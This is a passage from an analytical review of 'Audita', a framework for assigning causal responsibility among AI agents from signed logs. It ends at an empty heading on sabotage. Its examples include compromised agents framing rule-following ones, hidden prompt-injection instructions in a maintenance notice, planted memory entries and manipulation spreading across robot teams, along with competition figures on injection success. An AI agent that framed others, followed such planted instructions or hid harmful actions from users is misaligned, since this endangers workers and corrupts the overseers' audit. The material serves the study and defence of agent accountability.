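A *completion* is one way of filling the gaps in the record, by treating each missing message as either present or absent. The completion must be consistent with the surviving receipts and seals, and with the recorded physical events. Audita calculates the degree of responsibility in every completion and reports the two extremes:

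- lower end = the smallest value of ρ in any completion;
- upper end = the largest value of ρ in any completion.

Du and Chen do not explain why a missing message is treated as absent even when a seal proves that it existed. A natural reading is that the message might have had no bearing on the harm, so the auditor has to allow for a run in which it played no part.

In the earlier example, agents A and B each gave the same order to speed up, and each had a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Suppose someone then deletes B's order from the log.

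| Completion | A's degree | B's degree |
|---|---|---|
| B's order is present | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B's order is absent | 1 | 0 |
| Reported range | [1/2, 1] | [0, 1/2] |

A's lower end has not moved, and no deletion could have raised it. The auditor can always treat a deleted message as present, so every completion that was possible before the deletion is still possible, and the deletion only adds more. The added completions can reduce the smallest value or raise the largest, so the range can widen but never narrow. This argument is the core of Proposition 3 in *Audita*, which states that neither forgery nor deletion can raise the lower end for a principal whose own messages all verify.

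A reader who looked only at the upper end would wrongly conclude that A was solely responsible, when B's order would have caused the harm without A's. Du and Chen accept the higher figure because the surviving evidence no longer rules out that A acted alone. They expect a reader who gives the accused the benefit of the doubt to use the lower end.

Comparing the lower ends with each other can also mislead. They are 1/2 for A and 0 for B, which might suggest that B had nothing to do with the harm. An insurer might prefer the middle of each range, since civil disputes are often decided on what is more likely than not. That would give 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B, although the two were equal before the deletion. Proposition 3 does not prevent B's vendor from gaining in this way. These comparisons follow from the ranges and do not appear in *Audita*.

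### Erasing evidence does not clear the culprit

Theorem 3 in *Audita* addresses the opposite danger, that a culprit might escape blame by deleting messages. Suppose the certified record shows that B's degree of responsibility is at least r. To bring the lower end below r, an attacker must remove at least one message from every set that forces this result. If one such set survived intact, every completion would contain it, and the lower end would stay at r or above.

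A seal still holds each removed message's hash and an identifier for its author. The audit can therefore report that the lower figure depends on missing evidence and identify whose messages are missing. The upper end of B's range also stays at r or above, because one completion treats all the deleted messages as present, which restores the original grade. In the example, B's range of [0, 1/2] still includes its true grade.

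A similar rule covers breaches of duty. If B deletes the order that shows B broke the speed limit, Audita reports that missing evidence prevents a proper evaluation, rather than reporting that B complied.

Outsiders who never saw the original log can check these claims only if most of the parties who keep the seals are honest.

The warning identifies who wrote the missing message but not who deleted it. An operator that controls the storage could delete messages the routing agent wrote, and a reader might then suspect that agent of hiding something. Du and Chen do not discuss this risk. It would help if the audit also reported who controlled the stored messages.

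Some deletions may have a legitimate purpose. Audita lets an operator protect personal data by encrypting a message's content and later destroying the decryption key, which leaves the seal intact. The auditor could not then read the content, much as if someone had deleted it, so an operator could destroy evidence and claim to be protecting privacy.

If the whole log is gone, an auditor may still be able to find out who wrote a text. In *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), each agent uses a secret key to add a faint statistical pattern to its choice of words. An auditor with the keys can work out which agent wrote which part. The method assumes that the agents apply it honestly, so it does not protect against an agent that refuses. It also shows only who wrote the text, not whether the text caused harm.

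### Two gaps in the proofs

The definitions in *Audita* do not fully agree with its proofs, and the mismatch could harm an innocent party. Du and Chen do not mention the two problems below, which come from comparing the definitions with the proofs.

The first concerns citations: by definition, a message is certified only if every message it cites is available and certified too. Suppose B's order to speed up cites a stock report and A's does not. If someone deletes the report, B's order fails the check and becomes suspect, and Audita treats suspect messages as absent when it calculates the grades.

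A is then the only cause in every completion, so its range becomes [1, 1]. Proposition 3 rules out this rise in the lower end from 1/2 to 1. B's range becomes [0, 0], which contradicts Theorem 3, although the audit would still list B's order as suspect.

The proofs avoid this result by assuming that B's order remains certified. That assumption would be true if the definition were changed slightly to accept a citation if the cited hash appears in a published seal, even when nobody can produce the message. Du and Chen may have intended this, because they describe missing messages as ones that certified messages can cite.

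The second problem is more serious because it affects culpability as well as involvement. Suppose the speed agent has a duty not to exceed 1 metre per second until it receives a report that the corridor is clear. The agent receives the report and speeds up, but a worker then steps into the corridor. Somebody later deletes the report.

Audita judges each principal by the certified messages it had received. The report is no longer among them, so the agent appears to have broken the rule. Because the agent's order also contributed to the harm, the agent would meet both conditions for culpability even though it did what its duty required.

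Deleting a log entry can make compliant conduct appear to violate a rule, because the auditor may need the missing input to see that the conduct complied. This is an objection to Du and Chen's argument that a deletion cannot create a breach because it does not add any conduct by the accused.

The strict citation rule would prevent this error when the agent's order cites the report, because the order then becomes suspect along with the deletion and Audita cannot base a breach on it. Relaxing the rule to solve the first problem would remove that protection. Audita can avoid both problems by accepting citations to sealed messages and withholding any finding of breach that might depend on a missing input. The receipts would show which inputs the agent had received.

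Deleting a halt order creates a similar risk, because the supervisor may seem to have failed in its duty to send one. Audita avoids this if its register of duties records each omission when it happens, but not if an auditor infers them from the log afterwards.

Neither problem appeared in the tests. In 450 deletion cases, the reported range always contained the true degree of responsibility, Audita flagged every deletion, and the error never exceeded 0.122. The software may not apply the strict citation rule, or the tests may not have included deletions of this kind.

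The 0.122 figure is also hard to interpret, because Du and Chen do not say how they compare a range with a single true grade. In the example with A and B, the lower ends of the ranges are wrong about B by 1/2 and the upper ends are wrong about A by 1/2, so the combined error is 1/2 at either end. The published maximum is probably an average over several incidents, so the error in a single dispute could be larger.

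### What the rules require

The logging duty in the EU's AI Act now starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of high-risk system. Du and Chen read the Act as requiring that records exist, and their own proposal is that the records contain signatures, citations and seals. On that reading, an operator might meet its duty with a log it can edit at will.

A 2026 draft on agent audit trails was published through the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. According to Du and Chen, the draft specifies hash-chained records and relates them to the AI Act's article on logging. However, signatures are optional, and a single party writes the log. The format has no delivery receipts and does not record which earlier messages an agent relied on.

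An operator that followed the draft but didn't use signatures could alter an entry and recompute the chain, unless someone else had kept a copy of a later hash. The operator's own signature would not help a vendor much, because the operator could sign the altered version too. To rebut a false entry, the vendor would need its agents to sign their own messages and would need to keep its own copies of the receipts and seals.

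## Can an attacker make a rule-following party a true cause of the harm?

An attacker can do this even when the log is complete and authentic. Du and Chen construct two attacks in which a party that followed every rule becomes pivotal to the harm. The attacker signs its messages with its own valid key and never alters the stored record, so signatures and seals don't protect the victim.

### Waiting for a harmless message

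In the *conditioning* attack, the attacker makes its harmful act depend on an ordinary message from the victim.

The routing agent isn't the clearest victim, because its route put the vehicle in the corridor and contributed to the danger anyway. Suppose instead that the vehicle runs a fixed loop and that an inventory agent sends out a stock count every hour. Stock counts normally have no effect on vehicles. But a compromised speed agent follows this policy:

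- if a stock count has arrived, order 2 metres per second, which is over the limit, and cite the stock count;
- otherwise, order a normal speed.

A stock count arrives, the speed agent gives its order, and the vehicle passes within half a metre of a worker. An auditor using Audita would then go through these steps:

1. Every signature, citation, receipt and seal checks out, and no message is missing. There is only one way to complete the record, so the reported range has the same value at both ends.
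2. The first screening looks for a certified path from the stock count to the near miss. The speed agent's own citation supplies one.
3. The auditor removes the stock count and replays the incident. The speed agent orders a normal speed, and the worker is safe.
4. The stock count is therefore a minimal cause by itself, with nothing held fixed, and the inventory agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 0) = 1.

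None of these steps contains an error. Without the stock count, there would have been no near miss. Du and Chen conclude that no way of protecting the record can prevent this kind of attack.

The speed agent also gets a 1, because removing its order would have averted the danger too. It broke the speed limit, so Audita finds it culpable. The attack does not clear the attacker, but an insurer who looks only at the degrees of responsibility sees two agents with equal scores.

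The attacker would do better if no registered duty limited the speed in that corridor. Both agents would then be involved but not culpable, with identical scores. This follows from the definitions, although Du and Chen do not discuss it. The scores would be the same if an honest speed agent had read the stock count and misjudged the safe speed, so no one could infer malice from them.

### A harm that only the victim could prevent

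Du and Chen call the other attack *inevitability rigging*. The attacker takes a harm that was going to happen whatever the victim did, and changes the situation so that the victim could have prevented it.

In the simulated facility, the victim sends a vehicle along a permitted route, and another party breaks the speed limit. Under its declared policy, the attacker would have sent a second vehicle through the same corridor, and that vehicle would have endangered the worker even if the victim's had stayed away. Instead, the attacker gives a harmless command, and the second vehicle never enters the corridor.

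Suppose the victim is the routing agent and the attacker is a fleet agent that controls the second vehicle. With the speeding taken as given, there are four possibilities:

| Routing agent's message | Second vehicle | Near miss? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | Kept away (what happened) | Yes |
| Not sent | Kept away | No |
| Sent | Sent into the corridor | Yes |
| Not sent | Sent into the corridor | Yes |

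The first two rows show that the routing agent was pivotal. With the second vehicle out of the way, the worker would have been safe if the routing agent had withheld the routing message, so the agent's degree of responsibility is 1.

The fleet agent's degree is 0. The third row shows that the near miss would still have happened if the fleet agent had followed its declared policy and the routing agent had still sent its message. The fourth row shows that changing both agents' conduct would not have helped either. The fleet agent's command is therefore not a cause of the near miss, or even part of one. It is also not on any path from the routing message to the near miss, because it concerned a different vehicle.

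Du and Chen say that the victim's degree would have been 0 if the attacker had followed its declared policy, but by their formula it should be 1/2. In the third row, the two vehicles are duplicate causes. Changing both agents' conduct leads to the second row, where the worker is safe, so the two choices together form a minimal cause with two members. The degree would be 0 only if nobody could have kept the second vehicle away. This correction is inferred from the definitions. The attack still works, but its effect is smaller, since the victim's score rises from 1/2 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1.

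This attack is probably harder to carry out than conditioning, because the fleet agent has to know that a harm is coming or work with the party that causes it, while the speed agent only has to wait for a routine message. It is also harder to recognise as an attack, because the fleet agent made the corridor safer. An honest fleet agent that kept its vehicle away for a good reason would produce the same table.

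### Two places where the framer need not appear

An investigator who suspects a frame-up might look for a message that the framer signed on the path from the victim's message to the harm. This works against conditioning, where the speed agent's order connects the stock count to the moving vehicle. It fails against inevitability rigging because the fleet agent signed nothing on that path.

A framer isn't always a cause of the harm, so the list of causes may not include it. The speed agent is on that list, but the fleet agent isn't, because its degree of responsibility is 0.

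Du and Chen present the second attack partly to show that no theorem could guarantee either assumption. To find the fleet agent, an audit has to investigate what made the routing agent pivotal. That requires a separate calculation, which has its own risk of accusing a bystander.

### False blame and manufactured involvement

Security protocol researchers have long tried to protect honest parties from false blame. Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, proposed a general definition of accountability and applied it to protocols for contract signing, voting and auctions. Their definition includes a soundness condition, which allows a judge to blame a party only if that party deviated from the protocol.

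*Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2019) later added causation, defining misbehaviour as a deviation from the protocol that causes a security violation. Under this definition, a party that deviates without causing a violation has not misbehaved, and neither has a party that follows the protocol.

Under either definition, a judge could not blame the inventory agent, because it didn't deviate, but could still accurately report that the near miss depended on its stock count. Du and Chen argue that earlier definitions cannot express the victim's position, because they exclude only false blame and the victim is truly pivotal. This fairly describes what those definitions measure, but they already protect a rule-following party from a finding of misbehaviour, which is most of what Audita's finding of "involved, not culpable" achieves.

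*Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting* (Künnemann, Garg and Backes, 2021) describes an attack similar to conditioning, in which a party A attacks if it receives the message "go" from a party B and otherwise behaves honestly. If B sends the message privately, both parties have caused the violation, but an outsider sees the same events as when A attacks unprompted. A could therefore claim that B provoked it, whether or not B did.

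Künnemann and colleagues show that this problem makes full accountability impossible for any nontrivial protocol whose deviating parties can communicate privately. They solve it by having the judge consider only simple explanations, such as those in which no deviating party's behaviour depends on a condition. The simplest explanation in the provocation example is that A acted alone.

The same approach would give the right answer in the warehouse, where the simplest explanation is that the speed agent drove too fast, but only by ignoring the condition in the speed agent's policy that makes the attack work. The two cases also differ in their evidence, since B's "go" is hidden and improper, while the stock count is openly recorded and proper.

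### Judging only the accused's own conduct

Since an attacker can manufacture involvement, Du and Chen rely on the requirement of a breach to protect the victim. That requirement would not help if other parties could manufacture a breach too, so they restrict the evidence that can count towards one. A *content-determined duty* is a rule that a computer can check using only:

- the certified messages that the accused signed, and any required messages that it failed to send;
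- the certified messages that the accused cited or, according to the receipts, could have received by the time it acted.

For example, a duty might require the inventory agent to report the total of the counts it received from the shelves. An auditor can check this by adding up the counts and comparing the sum with the report. In the mathematics tests, each solver had to submit the answer it had reached in its own working.

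A rule such as "do not send messages that lead to accidents" would not qualify, because checking it requires knowing what happened afterwards. Another agent's claim that the inventory agent behaved badly is not evidence of a breach. The claim matters only if the inventory agent received it and had a duty to respond. The speed agent's citation therefore affects the finding on involvement but not the finding on breach.

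Theorem 1 in *Audita* states that if the verdict finds a principal culpable, that principal's own certified conduct violated one of its duties. In other words, a principal that complied with its duties can be found involved but never culpable, however many other principals conspire against it. The proof takes four steps:

1. A finding of culpability requires both a breach and a positive degree of responsibility.
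2. A finding of breach must point to certified messages that the accused signed, or to a required message that it failed to send.
3. Conspirators cannot sign as the accused without its key, and the auditor sets aside any forgery. Du and Chen add that deleting messages can only remove evidence of a breach.
4. If the accused's messages comply with its duties, there is nothing for a finding of breach to point to, so the verdict cannot find it culpable.

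The theorem holds because Du and Chen built the verdict so that only the accused's own conduct can establish a breach. They acknowledge this, calling the result "sound by careful construction". The theorem matters because the conditioning attack shows that a verdict based on causation alone would fail to protect the victim.

The deleted corridor report is an exception to the third step. A victim that breaks even an unrelated rule also loses the theorem's protection.

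The restriction on evidence also has a drawback. Suppose an agent follows every duty but makes an honest mistake that causes harm. Du and Chen prove that wherever such mistakes are possible, no content-determined standard can both clear all compliant conduct and catch every harmful wrong answer, because it would have to both clear and convict this agent. They choose to clear the agent, so an audit may find that an agent's error caused the harm and that nobody was culpable.

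### The test on 600 incidents

Du and Chen ran the two attacks in their simulated facility, in a total of 600 incidents. Every message passed its checks. In all 600 incidents, the victim's degree of responsibility was 1.0 and its culpability was 0.

The zeros are weak evidence of how well the system would handle new kinds of attack. Every victim complied with its duties, so Theorem 1 already implied that none would be convicted, and a single conviction would have meant a fault in the software. Du and Chen point out that they derived the attacks from their theorems, so the test shows only whether the software behaves as predicted.

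The scores of 1.0 also need some care because they depend on an assumption about what would have happened without a given message. When the simulator removes a message, it also removes every command that cites that message, directly or through a chain of citations. This method assumes that those commands would not have existed without the message, and the simulator does not test the assumption by rerunning the attacker's policy.

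This makes an easier attack possible. Suppose the speed agent was going to order 2 metres per second anyway, and cites the stock count only to implicate the inventory agent. The simulator would remove the speed agent's order along with the stock count, so the worker would be safe in the simulation. The inventory agent would then get a 1, even though the stock count made no difference to the danger. Du and Chen do not discuss this case, but it follows from their description of the simulator.

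Replaying the speed agent's actual program without the stock count would expose the false citation, because the agent would still order the high speed. The replay requires an exact copy of the agent and its settings. If an outside company hosts the agent's model, the investigator can only repeat the replay many times and estimate how often the danger recurs. In either case, the inventory agent would not be culpable, because someone else's false citation does not put it in breach.

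Judging by their formulas, simpler methods would do worse. Single-site scoring would give the inventory agent the full score and has no second test that could clear it. The Shapley value would split the score equally between the inventory agent and the speed agent.

### Does a deliberate later act clear the victim?

Audita leaves the victim on the list of causes, so readers must notice for themselves that it was not culpable. Removing the victim from the list would be a stronger defence. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré offer a rule for doing this in *Causation in the Law*, which Du and Chen cite as a source for the structure of their verdict. Under this rule, a deliberate later act breaks the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm. Audita's calculation does not include the rule, and the following assessment of how it would work is not from any of the sources.

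The rule works well for conditioning. The speed agent acted after the inventory agent and meant to cause harm, so its act breaks the causal chain from the stock count and leaves only the speed agent as a cause.

However, someone would have to prove that the speed agent acted deliberately. Its order looks the same in the log whether it came from a hidden policy or an honest misjudgement, and its vendor will claim it was a misjudgement. It is also unclear what "deliberate" means for a software agent, or whose intention would count if an outsider had compromised it. Künnemann and colleagues exclude intent and foreseeability from their definition of protocol accountability, noting that legal blame requires both.

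The rule does much less against inevitability rigging. The fleet agent may have acted before the routing agent did, and its command did not come between the route and the near miss, so it does not break the causal chain. The speeding would break the chain, and the rule would clear the routing agent, if the speed agent deliberately broke the limit after the routing agent sent its message, but not if the speed agent was careless. Either way, the verdict on the routing agent would not depend on what the fleet agent did.

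### Does it matter what the victim could foresee?

Neither victim had any reason to expect that its message would matter. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, build on a measure that takes this into account. It compares what the agent did with each alternative it had:

blameworthiness = (P(harm if it acts as it did) − P(harm if it takes the alternative)) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

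The probabilities are what the agent believed, or what it ought to have believed. N is larger than the cost of any option and determines how much weight costs receive. A negative difference in probability or cost counts as zero, and the final score is the highest score among the alternatives.

The inventory agent believed that a near miss was equally likely whether or not it sent the stock count. The difference is 0, so the agent's blameworthiness is 0. The routing agent may have known that any journey carries a slight risk, but its score would still be close to 0. The measure therefore protects the victim in both attacks. It also gives the speed agent a high score in the conditioning attack, because that agent knew what its order would do. The fleet agent scores 0, since it believed that the near miss would happen whichever option it chose.

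The attacker can weaken this defence by repeating the attack. Suppose three near misses have each followed a stock count. An investigator might now say that the inventory agent should have expected another count to raise the risk from 0 to 30%. If withholding the count would have cost 20, and N is 100, the agent's blameworthiness is 0.3 × (100 − 20)/100 = 0.24. The agent must then stop doing its job or accept some of the blame. These figures are invented, but the problem would arise under any standard based on what the agent should have known.

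Beliefs are also hard to establish from a log. In one of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven rejects a bill that everyone agrees should pass. Two members who voted no differ only in their beliefs. The first thought each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes and has a blameworthiness of 0.073, while the second thought the chance was 40% and has a blameworthiness of 0.125. A company whose agent is accused would have a strong incentive to describe the agent's beliefs as favourably as possible.

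#### Group blame brings the victim back

Friedenberg and Halpern point out that the individual measure can assign almost no blame to anyone. In their example, a hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman believes that at least ten others will overfish, so he thinks his own choice makes almost no difference, and his score is close to 0. Colluding agents that all sent the same dangerous command would escape blame in the same way, as they do under single-site scoring.

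They therefore also measure the blameworthiness of groups, based on what a group could have achieved by coordinating and how much effort or expense that would have taken. They then use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blame among its members. This method assigns blame to the fishermen, but it can also do so to the victim of a frame-up.

Suppose an investigator applies the group measure to the conditioning attack using hindsight beliefs, when everyone knows about the speed agent's policy. The inventory agent and the speed agent could each have prevented the near miss alone, so each receives 1/2 if changing course had no drawback. In the inevitability attack, if a normal speed would also have kept the worker safe, the routing agent and the speed agent each receive 1/2 and the fleet agent receives 0. Using the victim's own beliefs instead would bring its share back to about 0. Friedenberg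 and Halpern acknowledge that it is less clear whose beliefs to use for a group, and their definition leaves the choice open. The calculations for the two attacks apply their formula but do not appear in their paper.

Their measure also allows each agent only one action, and they leave sequences of actions to future work. That is a serious limitation in a warehouse, where agents act repeatedly and respond to each other.

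#### Knowing how to prevent the harm

*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) uses a yes-or-no test instead of probabilities. Many definitions of blameworthiness require only that the agent had some way to prevent the outcome, which is true of both victims. Naumov and Tao argue that when agents have imperfect information, an agent is blamable only if it also knew how to prevent the outcome.

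This test clears the inventory agent, which did not know that withholding a stock count would keep a worker safe. The routing agent is harder to clear, because it may well have known that sending no vehicles at all would prevent every near miss involving its vehicles. If the second vehicle was already out of the way and the routing agent knew it, then on a literal reading it knew how to prevent this near miss. Friedenberg and Halpern avoid that result by counting the cost of halting the warehouse. Neither paper considers such a case.

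Audita can take some account of foreseeability through its duties. Besides a specification standard, Du and Chen allow a "reasonable-agent standard" for judging a breach, provided that someone declares it and it depends only on the accused's own messages and inputs. For example, the inventory agent might have a duty to hold back its stock counts after receiving a signed warning that they were triggering dangerous speeds. An auditor could check the receipt for that warning without guessing what the agent believed. But unless the duty also specified who could issue a warning and on what evidence, the speed agent could send one itself.

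## Can the victim be made to break a rule, or the rule be chosen against it?

Theorem 1 protects a principal only if it complied with its duties during the incident. An attacker that cannot fake a breach can still try to provoke a real one, or push for the adoption of a rule that the victim's ordinary conduct would break.

### Compliance on every input

Du and Chen call a principal *robustly duty-compliant* if its policy satisfies its duties on every admissible input, meaning every combination of certified messages that it could receive or cite. Nobody can provoke such a principal into violating a duty, and by their corollary an audit will never find it culpable, whatever a coalition of attackers does.

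This condition is much stronger than the one in the theorem. An auditor can check from the record whether an agent complied in one incident, but not whether it would comply on every input, because that includes messages nobody has sent yet. A simple program can meet the condition. For example, if a controller reduces every speed order above 1 metre per second to 1 before signing it, anyone who reads the code can see that it will never break a limit of 1 metre per second. But a language model accepts free text, so no set of tests can cover every input it might receive.

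A *prompt injection* attack exploits this openness. Someone places instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a file, and the agent follows them although its user never asked for the result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack 13 leading models in this way. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

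These are rates per attempt, and an attacker can try more than once. If attempts against a given model were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need 8 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success against the weakest model and 139 against the strongest. Real attempts are not independent, but successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the competition.

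Dziemian and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A compromised agent inside a warehouse might have much of this information too. The figures come from models of late 2025, and newer models may have different rates. The organisers have repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

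The corollary requires the model to behave properly on every input, so even one successful attack means the condition is not met. The competition measured harmful actions rather than breaches of registered duties, but its results give little reason to think that a language model meets this condition by itself.

An operator could still meet the condition by adding a check between the model and its signing key. Du and Chen do not propose this, but their definition allows it, because a computer can evaluate every content-determined duty. The check would stop any message that breaks a duty from being signed, and would send a required message, such as a halt, if the model failed to. An attacker might then fool the model without making the principal break a rule.

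This works only if the duties never conflict. Suppose the supervisor must halt a vehicle within one second of a report that a person is nearby, and must never halt a vehicle on the loading ramp. An attacker that controls the sensor can wait until a vehicle is on the ramp and then report a person. The supervisor will then break one rule or the other. No policy can comply with both rules on every input, so the corollary does not protect the supervisor.

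### The routing agent breaks its own rule

Du and Chen do not work through a provoked breach, so the following example applies their definitions to one.

A sensor reports a worker in the corridor. The routing agent must not send vehicles there until it receives another report that the corridor is clear. A compromised maintenance agent then sends a routine notice about floor repairs with an instruction hidden in the text. The routing agent follows the instruction, orders a loaded vehicle into the corridor and cites the notice. The vehicle passes within half a metre of the worker.

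Without the routing agent's order there would have been no near miss, so the agent's degree of responsibility is 1. A receipt shows that it had the sensor's report when it gave the order, so it was in breach. The audit finds it culpable, which is correct by Audita's own terms because the finding rests on the accused's own certified conduct, as Theorem 1 requires.

The maintenance agent also gets a degree of 1, because removing its notice removes the order that cites it, but it is culpable only if it broke a duty of its own. If no rule limits what a maintenance notice may contain, the audit reports the manipulator as involved but not culpable, and the manipulated agent as culpable.

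The result for the maintenance agent depends on the record and the rules, while the routing agent is culpable every time:

| Where the instruction appears | Finding on the maintenance agent |
|---|---|
| In a notice that the order cites, and a duty forbids such content | Degree 1, culpable |
| In a notice that the order cites, and no duty forbids such content | Degree 1, not culpable |
| In a notice that the routing agent received but did not cite | Degree 0, not culpable |
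| In a document outside the recorded channel | Degree 0, and no sign of the instruction |

In the third row, the receipt proves that the notice arrived, but Audita's first screening checks for a path of citations to the harm and finds none. An attacker could therefore benefit from an instruction that also tells the victim what to cite. Du and Chen acknowledge the limit in the last row by assuming that principals influence each other only through recorded messages. Their separate theorem on tracing whoever shifted the blame assumes that the victim complied with its duties, so as stated it does not cover any of these cases.

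It may still be fair to hold someone responsible for the routing agent's conduct. Its vendor chose the model and could have added a check before signing. However, the operator may have decided to let the agent read unscreened notices, and that decision was not logged as a message. The audit would blame the agent without identifying which company made the mistake.

### Manipulation that spreads through a team

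One manipulated agent can pass the attacker's instruction on to others. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of robots that run on language models and coordinate by message. The attacker talked directly to one robot, which is more open than hiding instructions in a document. In one scenario, the robots patrolled a warehouse and had to stay within their assigned zones.

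Of the 832 unsafe events that Huang and colleagues counted, the first robot directly triggered 38.5%, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered 61.5%. About a tenth of the events came after the instruction had passed through at least five steps.

A model's resistance to harmful requests did not predict how well the team would resist the attack. GPT-5.1 had a perfect security score in a preliminary test of the warehouse robots. During the attack, the first robot carried out 77% of the attacker's requests that it had accepted. The team scored 0.62 out of 1 for "infectiousness", which measures how far the other robots broke the rules and gives more weight to influence that passed through several robots, so it is not the share of robots that broke the rules.

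The instruction may spread more slowly outside the simulation, because the published procedure selects which robot receives the message next and retries those that have not yet adopted it. It is unclear how far the instruction would have spread without this help.

Audita would treat each of these robots separately. A robot that left its zone signed its own order to move, so it would be in breach, and culpable if the move contributed to the harm. A robot that stayed in its zone and only forwarded the instruction might be labelled a "conduit". An attack on one robot could therefore produce a long list of culprits that doesn't include the source.

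### Harm from a planted memory

An agent may also act on a manipulated input long after receiving it. Many agents store notes between tasks, and an attacker can plant a false entry among them. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) tests the three methods from the Who&When benchmark on 64 cases in which a planted entry caused the harm. One method attributed the harm to the model in all 64 cases, another gave an ambiguous answer in all 64, and the third scored only 0.5. In one case, the agent cited the planted entry in its internal reasoning as a legal compliance requirement, but none of the safety checks had access to that reasoning.

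An operator that receives such a finding may apply the wrong fix. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that operators may retrain a model when they need to isolate its memory, which would leave the planted entry in place to cause further harm.

Replay gives better results. In *MemPoison* (2026), removing the planted entry reduced the rate of manipulated behaviour to below 3%. *MemAudit* (2026) uses the same idea to search for unknown entries. It estimates each memory's influence by replaying the task with that memory changed, and also looks for memories that do not fit with the rest.

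Finding the entry does not reveal who planted it. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes a test in which three memory systems had to label each entry as belonging to the agent's own user or to someone else. The content came from an attacker, but one system attributed 92.4% of the entries to its own user, and the other two attributed all of them that way. An agent that acts on a planted entry may also write the result into new entries, so that the original is no longer the only source (*MemoryDojo*, 2026).

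Audita could connect the harm to the sender if the routing agent still cited the original message months later. The agent seems unlikely to cite it when its memory labels the entry as an instruction from its own user. To trace the harm without that citation, an operator would have to record every change to an agent's memory along with the message that prompted it.

### Would a duty to resist manipulation help?

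Placing a duty on the agent that reads the message would not clear that agent of blame. Suppose a rule allows the routing agent to base its orders only on messages from the planner and the sensors. An auditor could check compliance from the agent's citations, and the finding would describe the fault more accurately, but the manipulated agent would have broken two rules instead of one. The duty would also give the agent's vendor a reason to make it omit suspicious messages from its citations, which would reduce the manipulator's degree to 0.

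The rules could instead excuse an agent whose breach resulted from manipulation. But a guilty agent could use this excuse by having an accomplice send it a suspicious notice before it does the damage. Replay would not expose the arrangement if the agent's program really waited for the notice. An agent could also blame an instruction from outside the record, which the auditor could not check.

A duty on senders looks more useful. If a maintenance notice may contain only a location, a time and a repair code, a computer can detect any other content. The maintenance agent in the example would then be culpable too, as in the first row of the table. Better still, the system could reject the notice before delivering it. Fixed formats would limit flexibility, however, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues regard free-form communication as essential to agents' ability to handle many kinds of task.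 A warehouse could probably use fixed formats for most of its messages, but an office assistant that reads email could not.

### Who writes the rules, and when?

An attacker that cannot change the victim's conduct may be able to change the rule. For example, if the speed agent orders 1.5 metres per second, it complies with a limit of 2 metres per second but breaks a limit of 1. Changing the limit can therefore change the verdict without any change to the log.

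Du and Chen tested how much depends on the choice of duty standard by changing only the standard and keeping the causal facts fixed. The degrees of responsibility stayed the same, but culpability flipped in 69.8% of the cases. They conclude that a verdict must always come with the standard used to reach it. The percentage depends on how far apart the standards were, which they do not describe, so it does not show how often the choice of standard would decide a real dispute.

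The choice of rule can also change the degree of responsibility for a failure to act. Audita treats a missing message as an event only if some duty required it. In the original warehouse incident, the supervisor had a degree of 1 because it sent no halt. If the operator had never registered a duty to halt, the missing halt would not appear in the calculation, and the supervisor's degree would be 0. An operator responsible for supervision could protect itself by leaving that duty out. This effect follows from the definitions, and the test with the 69.8% result does not seem to have covered it.

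If the standard is published, readers can see which rule decided the case, but not whether the rule was fair. Theorem 1 applies to any set of content-determined duties, including a set written to catch a particular agent. Du and Chen describe a registry of duties and ask which ones were in force at the time, but they do not say who may register a duty or who has to agree to it.

Someone who can add a rule after the incident can look through the victim's messages for anything unusual and prohibit it. Even a rule about message length would be enough, because Audita does not require the breach to be connected to the harm. Sealing the registry along with the messages would reveal such backdating.

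Even with a seal, an operator could write an unreasonable rule in advance. Suppose every agent must acknowledge each message within a tenth of a second, and busy agents often miss the deadline. Most of them would then be breaking the rule most of the time, so the verdict would depend almost entirely on involvement, which an attacker can create. The conditioning attack failed to convict an inventory agent that followed the rules, but it would succeed against one that was late with an acknowledgement.

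One remedy would be for the operator, the vendors and the insurer to sign the rules together before the system starts work, as Du and Chen suggest for the seals. The vendors could then object to a rule their agents were unable to meet. A vendor that joined later, or depended on the operator for most of its sales, might still have little choice but to sign.

### Why no rule catches every harmful mistake

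Even a fair set of rules has a limit, which Du and Chen call the completeness barrier. Their Theorem 4 concerns two properties that an auditor would like a standard for breach to have:

- It is *sound* if it clears all conduct that a duty-compliant policy could produce.
- It is *complete* if it catches every case in which an agent's final answer was wrong and contributed to the harm.

No content-determined standard has both properties if compliant agents can make honest errors. For example, suppose the routing agent follows the required procedure and estimates from sensor reports that a corridor will be clear in 20 seconds. The worker takes 30 seconds, so the vehicle arrives too early.

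This case alone proves the theorem. Soundness requires clearing the routing agent, because a compliant policy produced the estimate, but completeness requires blaming the agent, because the estimate was wrong and contributed to the near miss.

A second part of the theorem shows that closing the gap, by building a standard that is both sound and complete, is at least as hard as checking answers for the task in question. For any proposed answer to a mathematics problem, one can write a record in which a solver reaches that answer through consistent working. A sound and complete standard would flag this record exactly when the answer was wrong, so anyone could use the audit to check answers.

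If a computer can calculate the right answer from the agent's inputs, as with a total of shelf counts, the operator can register giving that answer as a duty. A compliant agent then cannot be wrong, so the theorem no longer applies, but honest mistakes now count as breaches. The theorem still applies where the answer depends on something outside the messages, such as how fast a worker will walk.

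### Sabotage that looks like an honest error

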